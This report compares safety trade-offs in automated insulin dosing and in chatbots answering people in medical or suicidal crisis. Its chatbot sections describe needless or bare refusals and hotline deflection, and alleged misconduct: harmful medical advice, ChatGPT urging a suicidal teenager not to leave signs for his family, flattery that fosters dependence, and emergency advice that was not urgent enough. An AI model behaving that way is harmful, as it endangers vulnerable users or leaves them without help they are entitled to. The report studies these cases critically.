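Kovatchev's formula makes a glucose level of 50 mg/dL about three times as risky as 180, and Magni's makes it about 16 times as risky. Suppose software chooses doses to minimise the average risk, and its predictions are always wrong by 40 mg/dL, equally likely to be too high or too low. It should aim for about 130 with Kovatchev's formula and 155 with Magni's. The user whose glucose falls by 40 per unit would therefore get about 0.6 units less insulin with Magni's.

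Accurate predictions would let the software aim lower, at 112.5 or 139. Unlike the threshold for braking, the best target depends on how accurate the predictions are, because a pump can vary the dose in small steps instead of choosing between two actions.

Companies keep many of their algorithms secret, so outsiders often cannot tell what the software minimises. However, Control-IQ's normal target range starts at 112.5 mg/dL, the zero-risk value in Kovatchev's formula, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

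### What the trials found

Automation can reduce both highs and lows, because software can adjust the dose day and night. In the main trial of Control-IQ, researchers randomly assigned 112 people aged 14 or over to the system and 56 to a pump and sensor they managed themselves. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that over six months, time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the control group. Control-IQ users also spent less time with low blood sugar than the control group. They had no severe lows and one case of ketoacidosis, caused by a failed infusion set, according to an FDA record summarised by Innolitics.

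*Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found that Control-IQ increased time in range by an average of 11.75 percentage points, or nearly three hours a day. Time spent low during the day fell by only 0.22 points, which could be chance. In a trial of 102 children aged two to six, described in *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation*, time in range rose from 57% to 69% over 13 weeks with Control-IQ, and from 55% to 56% with standard care. There were two severe lows among the 68 children using Control-IQ and one among the other 34, which is the same rate.

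Designers can use better blood sugar control mainly to reduce lows or mainly to reduce highs. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* tested an algorithm that was deliberately made less aggressive "to emphasize safety". Thirty-six adults used the automated system and an ordinary pump with a sensor for 12 days each, in random order. With the automated system, their blood sugar was in range 69% of the time and too low 1.6% of the time, compared with 61% and 3.5% with the ordinary pump.

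Setting the standard for passing a trial also involves a value judgement. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes of the MiniMed 780G System*, one test for children allowed time below 54 mg/dL, a more dangerous level, to be up to 2 percentage points above a benchmark of 0.71%. A system could in principle have passed with children averaging nearly 39 minutes a day below that level, although guidelines recommend less than 1%, or about 14 minutes. A margin this wide makes it easier for a trial to succeed, but also easier to approve a system that causes more lows.

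The next step is to remove the need to enter meals, which people often forget or misjudge. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes two randomised trials that tested a patient-built system without meal entries. In CLOSE-IT, adults used the system with meal entries for 12 weeks, then either continued or stopped entering meals for another 12. Time in range was 69% for those who continued and 66% for those who stopped. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, small enough to meet the trial's criterion for treating use without meal entries as no worse. In Pancreas4ALL, 16 adolescents at a camp spent about 80–83% of the time in range whether or not they entered meals, but they tried each method for only three days. No company had approval for use without meal entries when the review came out in January 2026.

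Improvements have been larger in type 2 diabetes, in which the body usually still makes some insulin. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten randomised trials with 786 adults and found that automation increased time in range by 22 percentage points. In one trial of a fully automated system in 26 adults on dialysis, blood sugar was in range 53% of the time with automation and 38% without, and too low 0.1% of the time with automation and 0.2% without, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*.

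### The systems patients built

People with diabetes and their families built automated systems years before any company sold one. Under the slogan #WeAreNotWaiting, they connected pumps and sensors to small computers, and later phones, and published the code. Users then asked for better control after meals, so developers changed the OpenAPS algorithm to give frequent small doses as soon as glucose rose unexpectedly.

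Some people preferred these systems even after commercial ones appeared. Lal and colleagues criticise commercial systems for a "one-size-fits-all" design that limits how much users can adjust them. In an abstract on Stanford Health Care's website, Braune, Hussain and Lal (2023) object that companies keep their algorithms secret even though the algorithms make "life and death decisions".

*A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* includes a British comparison of 30 people using patient-built systems with 38 using the Medtronic 670G, an early commercial system. Blood sugar was in the target range 78.5% of the time for people using patient-built systems and 68.2% for those using the 670G. It was also too low slightly more often with the patient-built systems, 3.2% of the time compared with 2.6%, though this difference could easily be due to chance.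 People who build their own system are probably unusually committed to managing their diabetes, so the software may explain only part of their better results.

The randomised CREATE trial deals with that problem. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes how researchers at four sites in New Zealand compared an open-source algorithm with a pump and sensor that users managed themselves, over 24 weeks. Lal and colleagues call it a landmark trial that gave compelling evidence of safety and effectiveness, but they are not neutral, since their co-author Dana Lewis belongs to the OpenAPS project. *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) reports that a smaller trial, with 20 participants, found results similar to those of commercial systems and raised no safety concerns.

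### The FDA's rules and Tidepool Loop

When the FDA authorised Control-IQ in December 2019, it created a new category for dosing software that can work with separately approved sensors and pumps. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the conditions, known as special controls. Among other things, manufacturers must

- provide clinical data that represent the intended users,
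- show that treatment stays safe if the software loses contact with the sensor or pump,
- keep a record of commands, alarms and malfunctions, and
- warn against use in children except where evidence shows that it is safe.

They must also document how their risk controls affect the device's essential performance. Uber had no comparable duty when it delayed its test car's braking. But the rule does not set how much performance a company should give up for safety. Many of its conditions require only what is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", so the company and the agency's reviewers decide case by case.

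Tidepool, a nonprofit organisation, used these rules to seek approval for an app based on Loop, one of the patient-built systems. Its chief executive, Howard Look, has a child with diabetes, according to DiMe's *Tidepools Regulatory Journey Case Study*. In a document for the FDA, Tidepool (2019) proposed adding "guardrails" to Loop's settings. The resulting app lets users set a blood sugar target between 87 and 180 mg/dL but warns them if they go outside 100–115.

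Tidepool submitted an observational study of Loop instead of a randomised trial. Among 175 participants whose age, insulin and settings matched the planned product, time in range rose from 62% to 70%, and severe lows fell from 192 to 42 per 100 person-years. The study had no control group, and the fall in severe lows probably overstates the benefit, because people may try a new system after a bad few months that would have ended anyway. Among the 19 participants aged 14 to 17, the rate of severe lows rose from 42 to 89, but there were only two events before and five after.

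The FDA cleared the Tidepool Loop app in January 2023, 767 days after Tidepool applied. The agency was still uncertain how the system would perform in a broader population and planned to order a further study once the app was in use. That was a reasonable concern, since 68% of the 175 participants came from households earning at least $100,000. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for DEKA Loop, a version of the same software built into a pump, shows that the study had not begun when it was written because Tidepool Loop was not yet on sale. The agency cleared DEKA Loop using the same clinical evidence and said it would order a study of that system too. Tidepool says its algorithm is now part of twiist, a commercial system.

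### Who should be able to choose a lower target

Manufacturers disagree about how low users should be able to set their glucose target. The lowest setting is 80 mg/dL on CamAPS FX and 87 on Tidepool Loop. Control-IQ+, the current version of Control-IQ, has fixed target ranges that start at 112.5 in normal use, according to Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology*.

Many users want lower blood sugar targets. *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* reports that 61% of users had chosen the lowest one available, 110 mg/dL. A lower option was one of users' two most common requests (Fallabel, 2025, *Insulet’s Updated Omnipod 5 Algorithm Approved by FDA*). The FDA cleared a target of 100 mg/dL in December 2025, and the manufacturer, Insulet, launched it in the US in June 2026 (Fierce Biotech, *Insulet debuts latest enhancement*).

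The main argument for giving adults this choice is respect for their autonomy, since they face both dangers themselves. Their circumstances also differ. In pregnancy, for example, high glucose can harm the baby, so doctors recommend tighter control. Control-IQ has no pregnancy setting. In the trial that supported its approval for pregnant women in April 2026, participants used its sleep mode most of the time because that mode has a narrower target range. An adjustable target would have been simpler. Refusing the choice may also lead some users to build systems without guardrails.

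Some evidence suggests that lower targets can be safe. *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings* followed children and young adults who switched to the recommended settings, which combine a target of 100 with a more aggressive insulin setting. Time in range rose from 72% to 75%, with no significant increase in lows and no severe lows. But the study had no control group, and most participants already had a target of 100, so it is weak evidence about lowering the target.

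The case against is that lows become dangerous quickly. Someone whose target is too high can change it next month, although damage already done may be permanent. A severe low may leave someone too confused to treat it, and a driver having one may injure other people. Users may also underestimate the danger. Loop users had many severe lows before the study, and Tidepool's application suggests this may be because they were especially keen to avoid high glucose. Such people are probably the most likely to choose a low target.

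For adults, a limited range of settings with a moderate default and clear warnings seems a reasonable compromise. It lets people act on their own priorities while making it hard to choose an extreme setting by accident.

Children need more protection because they bear the consequences of a choice their parents make. A young child may not recognise low blood sugar or be able to ask for help. But children also have more years ahead in which high glucose can do damage, so a high target is not automatically the safe choice. In Ware and colleagues' data, young children had targets of 120 or more on 48% of days, compared with 22% for adults. Compared with targets of 100–119, targets of 140–159 went with about five more hours of high glucose for each hour less of low glucose. Parents who fear lows may find that worthwhile, but a doctor should show them how much more time their child could spend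 with high glucose.

A target below 100 is harder to justify for the youngest children, who on average exceeded the recommended limit for low blood sugar at those settings. Parents could limit such a target to the night, when meals and exercise disturb glucose least. The children's night-time lows stayed within the guidelines at every target except 80–89, but a sleeping family may take longer to notice a problem.

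## Chatbots used by people in danger: helping without making things worse

People ask chatbots whether a chest pain can wait until morning, and some say they want to die. A chatbot can only produce text, so any harm depends on what the reader does next, but a dangerous answer can still lead to a death, and so can a refusal that leaves someone without help. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has repeatedly changed how its models handle these conversations, and families of users who died are suing it.

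### How text can injure someone

Someone who is suicidal may ask a chatbot for a method, and a factual answer can lead them to act on an impulse that would have passed. Wrong medical advice causes harm more slowly. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the drug that controlled her seizures. OpenAI can still contest both allegations in court.

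Refusing to discuss these subjects would prevent some harm but cause other harm, because someone who can't get an answer from a chatbot at 11 pm may have nobody else to ask. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, and that users in underserved rural areas of the United States send nearly 600,000 messages about healthcare a week. OpenAI has a commercial interest in these figures, and they don't show how many people got good advice.

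Referring a suicidal person to a crisis line is safer than a bare refusal, but it can still leave them to find help alone. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor who helped study chatbots' answers about suicide, complained that the chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person" by telling them to call a hotline (Fortune, 2025). A doctor who believes a patient is in immediate danger can have them held for a time, whereas a chatbot can only keep talking or alert somebody else.

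A chatbot can vary the help it offers. Suppose 1,000 people ask how much of a common painkiller is safe to take in a day, and five of them are thinking about an overdose. A refusal would leave the other 995 without a fact printed on the packet. An answer that gives the safe limit, urges anyone who has exceeded it to get help at once and asks how the person is feeling would serve nearly all 1,000. A question about which drugs are most dangerous in overdose is much harder to handle, because a nurse and a suicidal teenager would be asking for the same fact.

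### Judging the answer instead of the question

Developers used to train models mainly to either answer a request or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how easily this fails. Researchers at OpenAI gave o3, an older model, two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the neutrally worded version and refused the more suspicious-sounding one, although both asked for the same information. The refusal depended on the user's apparent intent, which the user can disguise.

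OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a different method, called *safe completions*. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without usable detail, and a refusal that gives reasons and alternatives. It then practises on risky requests while grading models score its answers. One score, $s$, runs from 0 for a severe breach of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for full compliance. The other, $h$, measures helpfulness from 0 to 1, and an answer can earn it by doing what the user asked or by supporting the user's wellbeing in some other way. The reward for each answer is

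$$r = h \times s.$$

The invented scores below show what this encourages.

| Answer to a risky question | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Detailed answer with a minor policy breach | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

A bare refusal earns almost nothing, so the model learns to offer something better. But the last answer earns slightly more than the third, even though it breaks the policy. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy. Multiplying the two scores is less strict than that, because it treats a 10% loss of safety as no worse than a 10% loss of helpfulness. The value judgement here lies in how severely the grading model marks each kind of breach, which is harder for outsiders to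 see and dispute than the 100 to 1 ratio the ACAS X engineers published.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. One pair differed only in safety training. The other was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than its pair |
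|---|---|---|
| Test model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Test model trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (trained to refuse) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (trained on safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The new method made answers far more helpful without making them less safe, so it seems to have improved the trade-off between the two. Failures also became milder. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The human comparisons are better evidence of helpfulness than OpenAI's automated scores. The automated scale gives a bare refusal one point out of four and a refusal with safety advice two, so adding advice to refusals automatically raises a model's score.

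These results may not carry over to suicide. The study reports results for illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, but not for self-harm. Judging the answer also works less well when the same words can be harmless to one reader and deadly to another. Under OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour, the model should disengage politely once a user states a clear intention to do harm. That is sensible when someone wants to blow up a building, but it would be one of the worst responses to someone who has just said they want to kill themselves.

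*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model's decision to refuse but steers the wording towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. This could help a person in crisis who asks for something that no chatbot should provide.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, relies more on written guidance. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. It asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best way to respond to all of them. Some requests are dangerous enough to decline even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt others, while low-risk requests can be fine to answer even if most senders mean harm. This is the threshold rule in words, but the model has to judge the losses itself. Some protections are fixed, however. When someone's life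 is at risk, Claude should point them to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the business using the model has instructed.

### How OpenAI ranked safety, freedom and privacy

On 16 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* which principles the company puts first when they conflict. He wrote that adults should have as much freedom as possible without causing harm, and that their conversations deserve the kind of legal protection given to talks with a doctor or lawyer. For teenagers, he put safety ahead of both freedom and privacy.

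| Situation | Adult | Under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for flirtatious conversation | ChatGPT should provide it | ChatGPT should decline |
| Asks for help with a story that depicts a suicide | ChatGPT should help | ChatGPT should decline |
| Has suicidal thoughts | No instructions by default, and no promise to contact anyone | OpenAI tries to contact the parents, then the authorities if harm is imminent and it cannot reach them |

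Altman wants to protect privacy because people tell AI systems unusually personal things. He wants to protect teenagers because the technology is new and powerful and minors need significant protection. The technology is just as new to adults, so the ranking assumes that adults can judge its risks for themselves. That assumption is fair for most adults but much weaker for those in a suicidal crisis, whose judgement may be impaired, and the danger does not change when someone turns 18.

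The ranking for adults also has exceptions, and safety outranks privacy when the danger seems great enough. Automated systems monitor for serious misuse, and OpenAI's staff may review conversations that involve a threat to someone's life.

To apply different rules, OpenAI has to know who is under 18, so it planned software that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. Altman said he would rather mistake an adult for a teenager than the reverse, so users whose age is in doubt get the version for teenagers. A misjudged adult loses some freedom and may have to show identification, which Altman called a privacy compromise worth making, while a teenager mistaken for an adult loses the extra protection altogether.

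Contacting parents requires stronger evidence, because suicidal messages are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. In a million messages, it would flag 475 real cases and about 10,000 harmless messages, or about 21 false alarms for each real case. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough of the real cases.

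The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what ChatGPT does in response. If it asks whether the person is all right, 21 needless questions for each person in danger seems acceptable. Phoning 21 families needlessly is far worse, and some teenagers are in distress because of their parents. The two responses need separate thresholds, as gentle slowing and hard braking do in a car. Altman's statement gives no threshold for contacting parents.

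OpenAI previewed parental controls less than two weeks later. *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (Vaishnavi J, 2025) describes how these let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and customise how ChatGPT works for them. In January 2026 the company began introducing age prediction. OpenAI kept the same order of priorities in its teen safety plan for Japan, where it wrote that ChatGPT should answer a 15-year-old differently from an adult.

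In 2026 OpenAI also described *safety summaries*, which help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over many messages. In the company's tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries. If outside tests confirm this, the summaries help ChatGPT recognise more people in danger without making it worse for everyone else.

### What clinicians could not agree on

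In October 2025 OpenAI reported that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped it improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. They wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated ChatGPT's responses, and advised on the general approach. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. In automated tests of more than 1,000 such conversations, the updated model met OpenAI's definition of a good answer 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5.

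OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the 9% failure rate is much higher than the rate in ordinary use. The ordinary rate still matters because so many people are involved. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is more than a million people a week, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). If 1% of them received a harmful answer, that would be more than 10,000 people.

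The figures also combine different kinds of failure. An answer can fall short of OpenAI's definition because it is dangerous or because it is cold and evasive, and the company gives no separate rate for needless refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether the update reduced both errors or reduced one by allowing more of the other. The ACAS X engineers reported near collisions and alerts separately, which made that comparison possible.

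When clinicians judged whether the same response was desirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. If every response were either good or bad, and clinicians were equally accurate and made errors independently, this would mean each was right about 82–87% of the time. But some of the disagreements may have no right answer. GPT-5's score of 91% measures how closely it follows OpenAI's definitions, on a subject where clinicians often disagree.

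Some disagreements are probably factual. Clinicians may differ on whether a particular reply makes a person more likely to call a friend, and a trial could test that. Others are about values, such as how far to respect an adult's wish not to involve their family. More data would not settle those, so ChatGPT probably has no single correct setting.

Some settings are still indefensible. Clinicians who disagree about tone would presumably all object to giving a suicidal person a method. Within such limits, OpenAI could let adults choose a setting, as some insulin pumps let users choose a blood sugar target. One person may want ChatGPT to suggest professional help early, while another may stop talking if it does. OpenAI could also publish the kinds of response that divided its clinicians and explain how it chose between them. In its October report, the company gave the rate of disagreement but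 didn't explain what it did about it.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In October they amended their complaint to allege that the company had deliberately weakened its safeguards twice, "both times to increase user engagement", according to *News Alert* (2025), a one-page summary of the new complaint. The amendment changes the accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

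The allegation depends on changes to OpenAI's written instructions for its models. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) describes these changes.

| Date | Instruction on self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse to discuss it |
| May 2024 | Do not change the subject or end the conversation, and do not encourage or enable self-harm |
| About February 2025 | A new list of banned content leaves out self-harm, but the ban on encouraging or enabling it remains elsewhere |

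Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, calls the 2024 instructions contradictory. Skilled people can reconcile them, as crisis-line workers do every day. OpenAI could have tested before release whether GPT-4o could do the same over hundreds of messages. The family's lawyers say the company tested the model for one week instead of months to launch before Google's Gemini.

The wording alone does not reveal why OpenAI made the change. A company might tell its model not to end a conversation because it wanted people to spend more time with the product, or because it had listened to complaints about chatbots abandoning people in distress. Internal messages from the time would be much better evidence of motive. Removing self-harm from the list of banned content is harder to explain as compassion, although the remaining ban still prohibited the model from encouraging suicide.

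After the February change, Adam's use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred in April, and the share about self-harm grew tenfold. This fits the family's account, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have done the same under the old rules. One reported exchange is more damaging because ChatGPT may have closed off a chance of help. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave something out for his family to find, ChatGPT urged him not to and suggested that their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him.

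In its defence, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company argues that the full chat history shows ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that dated from years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI promised to handle such cases with care, transparency and respect.

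The referrals show that ChatGPT did not simply ignore the danger, but also that it detected the danger repeatedly and responded only by repeating advice that wasn't working. At a few hundred chats a day, 100 referrals would have been a small part of what Adam read. OpenAI relied on a suicidal teenager to act on them, much as Uber had relied on a distracted operator to act when its software would not. Five months after Adam's death, OpenAI promised to contact parents, which suggests that it no longer considers referrals alone enough.

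No court has decided between these accounts. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) addressed a request to coordinate *Raine* with other ChatGPT cases, and OpenAI confirmed that the court had combined several of them into a single California proceeding. In August, San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Lawyers filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the others.

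### Emergency advice from ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users link their medical records and ask about their care, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it tells people how soon to see a doctor. Clinicians wrote 30 cases, each in one version with symptoms only and another with test results. Before the test, three doctors decided how urgent each case was. In half of the cases, only one level of urgency was correct. The researchers ran all 60 versions under 16 conditions, changing the patient's race and sex, whether relatives or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

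| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough or too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | 65% (all too urgent) |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 7% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 23% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% (all not urgent enough) |

OpenAI could not correct both of the large errors by moving a single threshold. Making ChatGPT Health more cautious would send more people to the emergency department when they need it, but it would also send still more people with sore throats to a doctor needlessly. ChatGPT Health needs to get better at telling mild cases from severe ones. Its over-cautious errors are also much less serious than its under-cautious ones. Most of the over-cautious answers recommended a scheduled appointment, and none told a patient who could have stayed at home to go to the emergency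 department.

The widely reported 52% figure comes from only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it made no such errors in 128 responses. Including these would lower the rate to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, because that depends on which emergencies users have.

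In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified signs that the patient was not breathing well enough, but wrote that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". Its explanations suggest that it applied the wrong standard, since an emergency visit does not require proof. If missing respiratory failure is 100 times as bad as a needless trip to hospital, the patient should go once the probability of respiratory failure passes about 1%. In borderline cases, the recommended urgency also changed in 13% of responses when friends or family played down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise.

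ChatGPT Health's suicide safeguard, a banner linking to the US helpline 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, appeared inconsistently. In one case, a 27-year-old patient described suicidal thoughts and a possible method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the danger. Ten of the 14 versions of the suicide cases never triggered it. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had, although having a method in mind usually means greater danger. This pattern looks like a defect, because no judgement about how much false alarms matter would produce it.

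OpenAI replied that people normally use ChatGPT Health in a conversation, where they can answer follow-up questions, while the study allowed only one message and one recommendation. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that only a limited number of users had access and that the company was still working on safety before a wider release, but Ramaswamy and colleagues say the product has reached millions. Real users leave out symptoms and misreport them, so conversation could make the results worse as well as better.

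A later experiment supports OpenAI's point that the form of the test matters. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*) gave the same four emergency descriptions to six other models. When the models had to choose one of four letters, as in the original study, 17% of their answers were not urgent enough. With patient-style messages, the rate was 50% when the models answered in free text and 21% when they had to choose a letter.

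In every free-text failure, the model advised same-day care, which counted as too slow on the four-level scale. Many answers also told patients to go to hospital if a further check or symptom was worrying, but a single exchange cannot test whether patients would go. The results cast doubt on the 52% figure, but they do not show that free conversation is safer. Advice to see a doctor today is nearly right at noon, but a patient who follows it at 11 pm, when most clinics have closed, may wait until morning.

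Other models have had lower error rates in tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, evaluated 150 responses per model to patients' questions about breathing problems.

| Model | Not urgent enough | Too urgent | Not urgent enough in high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% | 16% |
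| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% | 22% |

ChatGPT-5.5 missed fewer dangers without raising more false alarms, so it seems to judge urgency better rather than simply being more cautious. The three models failed to give a clear recommendation in only 1–4% of responses, which suggests refusing to advise is now the rarer problem for this kind of question. But each model gave only 50 responses to high-risk cases, so ChatGPT-5.5's true rate of missed dangers in such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

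### Regulators and state lawsuits

A company needs FDA clearance to sell an automated insulin pump, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health without it. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for, and OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as a tool for "support, not diagnosis". In November 2025, an FDA committee that can advise the agency but cannot make rules met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that chatbots which advise people on urgent medical decisions may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do. The case is strong for a product that reads a user's medical records and tells them whether to go to hospital, however its maker describes it.

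Since January 2026, California has regulated *companion chatbots*, which can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The law, SB 243, requires operators to have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI and remind them to take breaks. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

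The law requires a procedure but sets no acceptable rate of missed danger or needless intervention, so the company chooses the threshold for intervening. Counting referrals could also mislead. The total would be high if a chatbot showed a hotline number at every mention of sadness, or if it repeated the hotline number to one person 100 times without effect. Counting the users who accepted help would be more useful, but the company would have to monitor people more closely to do so, which would somewhat reduce their privacy.

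State attorneys general have turned to consumer law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without basis that its products were safe. Their examples of unsafe behaviour include failing to discourage suicide, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging delusions. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent on ChatGPT, and that its age ratings of 12+ and 13+ falsely reassured parents.

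Courts in nine states may now consider similar claims and could reach different conclusions. A case about misleading statements differs from one about how a chatbot should behave, because OpenAI could address the first either by making ChatGPT safer or by promising less. A parent who reads a more modest promise still cannot tell how often ChatGPT will miss a child in danger.

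## Who decides: designers, the people affected and regulators

In most of the seven cases, the people who decided how much safety to trade for performance were not the people a bad decision would harm. Companies and technical experts made most of these decisions. Regulators reviewed some in advance and others only after someone had died.

| Case | Who set the balance | Whom they consulted | What they published | Who bore the remaining risk |
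|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft warnings (ACAS X) | Engineers working for the FAA | Aviation experts and pilots | The early costs and many of the later changes | Passengers and crews |
| Uber's test car | Uber | Nobody outside the company, on the NTSB's account | Nothing before the crash | Pedestrians, other drivers and the operator |
| US braking rule | NHTSA set the tests, and carmakers choose when the car brakes | The public, who sent over 1,000 comments | The tests and NHTSA's reasons | Pedestrians and people in cars, including the car behind |
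| Waymo's robotaxis | Waymo | The state regulator took comments on the service, not on the driving style | General descriptions, often after an incident | Other road users, passengers and people waiting for ambulances |
| Collaborative robots | An ISO committee, then the firm installing the robot | Manufacturers and technical experts | The force limits and the formula, but not how the committee weighed output | Workers |
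| Insulin pumps | Manufacturers, under FDA conditions, and some users | FDA reviewers, and users of patient-built systems | Target ranges, but often not the algorithm | Users, including children |
| Chatbots (OpenAI) | OpenAI | More than 170 clinicians | Its priorities and some test results | Users in danger and their families |

Adults with insulin pumps come closest to deciding for themselves, because they face the dangers of both high and low blood sugar and some pumps let them choose the target level. Pedestrians have the least say, since they face risks from test cars, robotaxis and ordinary cars without buying any of them. Public bodies and standards committees generally published numbers that outsiders could check, while companies mostly described their priorities in words, perhaps partly because such numbers would help anyone suing them.

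### What designers say about their own choices

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked its own AI developers how they handle conflicts between principles. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 21 scientists and engineers, held between February and April 2021. Each interviewee received a summary of the Australian government's eight AI principles, picked the three or four that mattered most in their work, and described how they had dealt with them. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, but the right to contest a system's decisions in only eight.

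The developers talked openly about giving up some accuracy to get a model they could explain. They disagreed about who is responsible for the results. One who worked on autonomous systems said the creator of a technology is as responsible for what happens as the people who decide how to use it. Another said developers can't control whether a system still works in ten years. The first developer also questioned the usual safeguard of a human supervisor, because a drone's remote pilot may try to switch off automatic flight and find that nothing happens.

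Sanderson and colleagues conclude that weighing risks and benefits "should not fall to the designers and developers of AI systems alone". They want professional codes, regulation and legal accountability to support developers. This recommendation goes beyond what the interviews show, since the study did not compare the developers' choices with anyone else's. All the interviewees also worked for one public research agency, where commercial pressure is probably weaker than at a company racing to launch a taxi service. Still, if colleagues in the same organisation disagree about whether they are responsible at all, their employer can't assume they will all weigh risks the same way.

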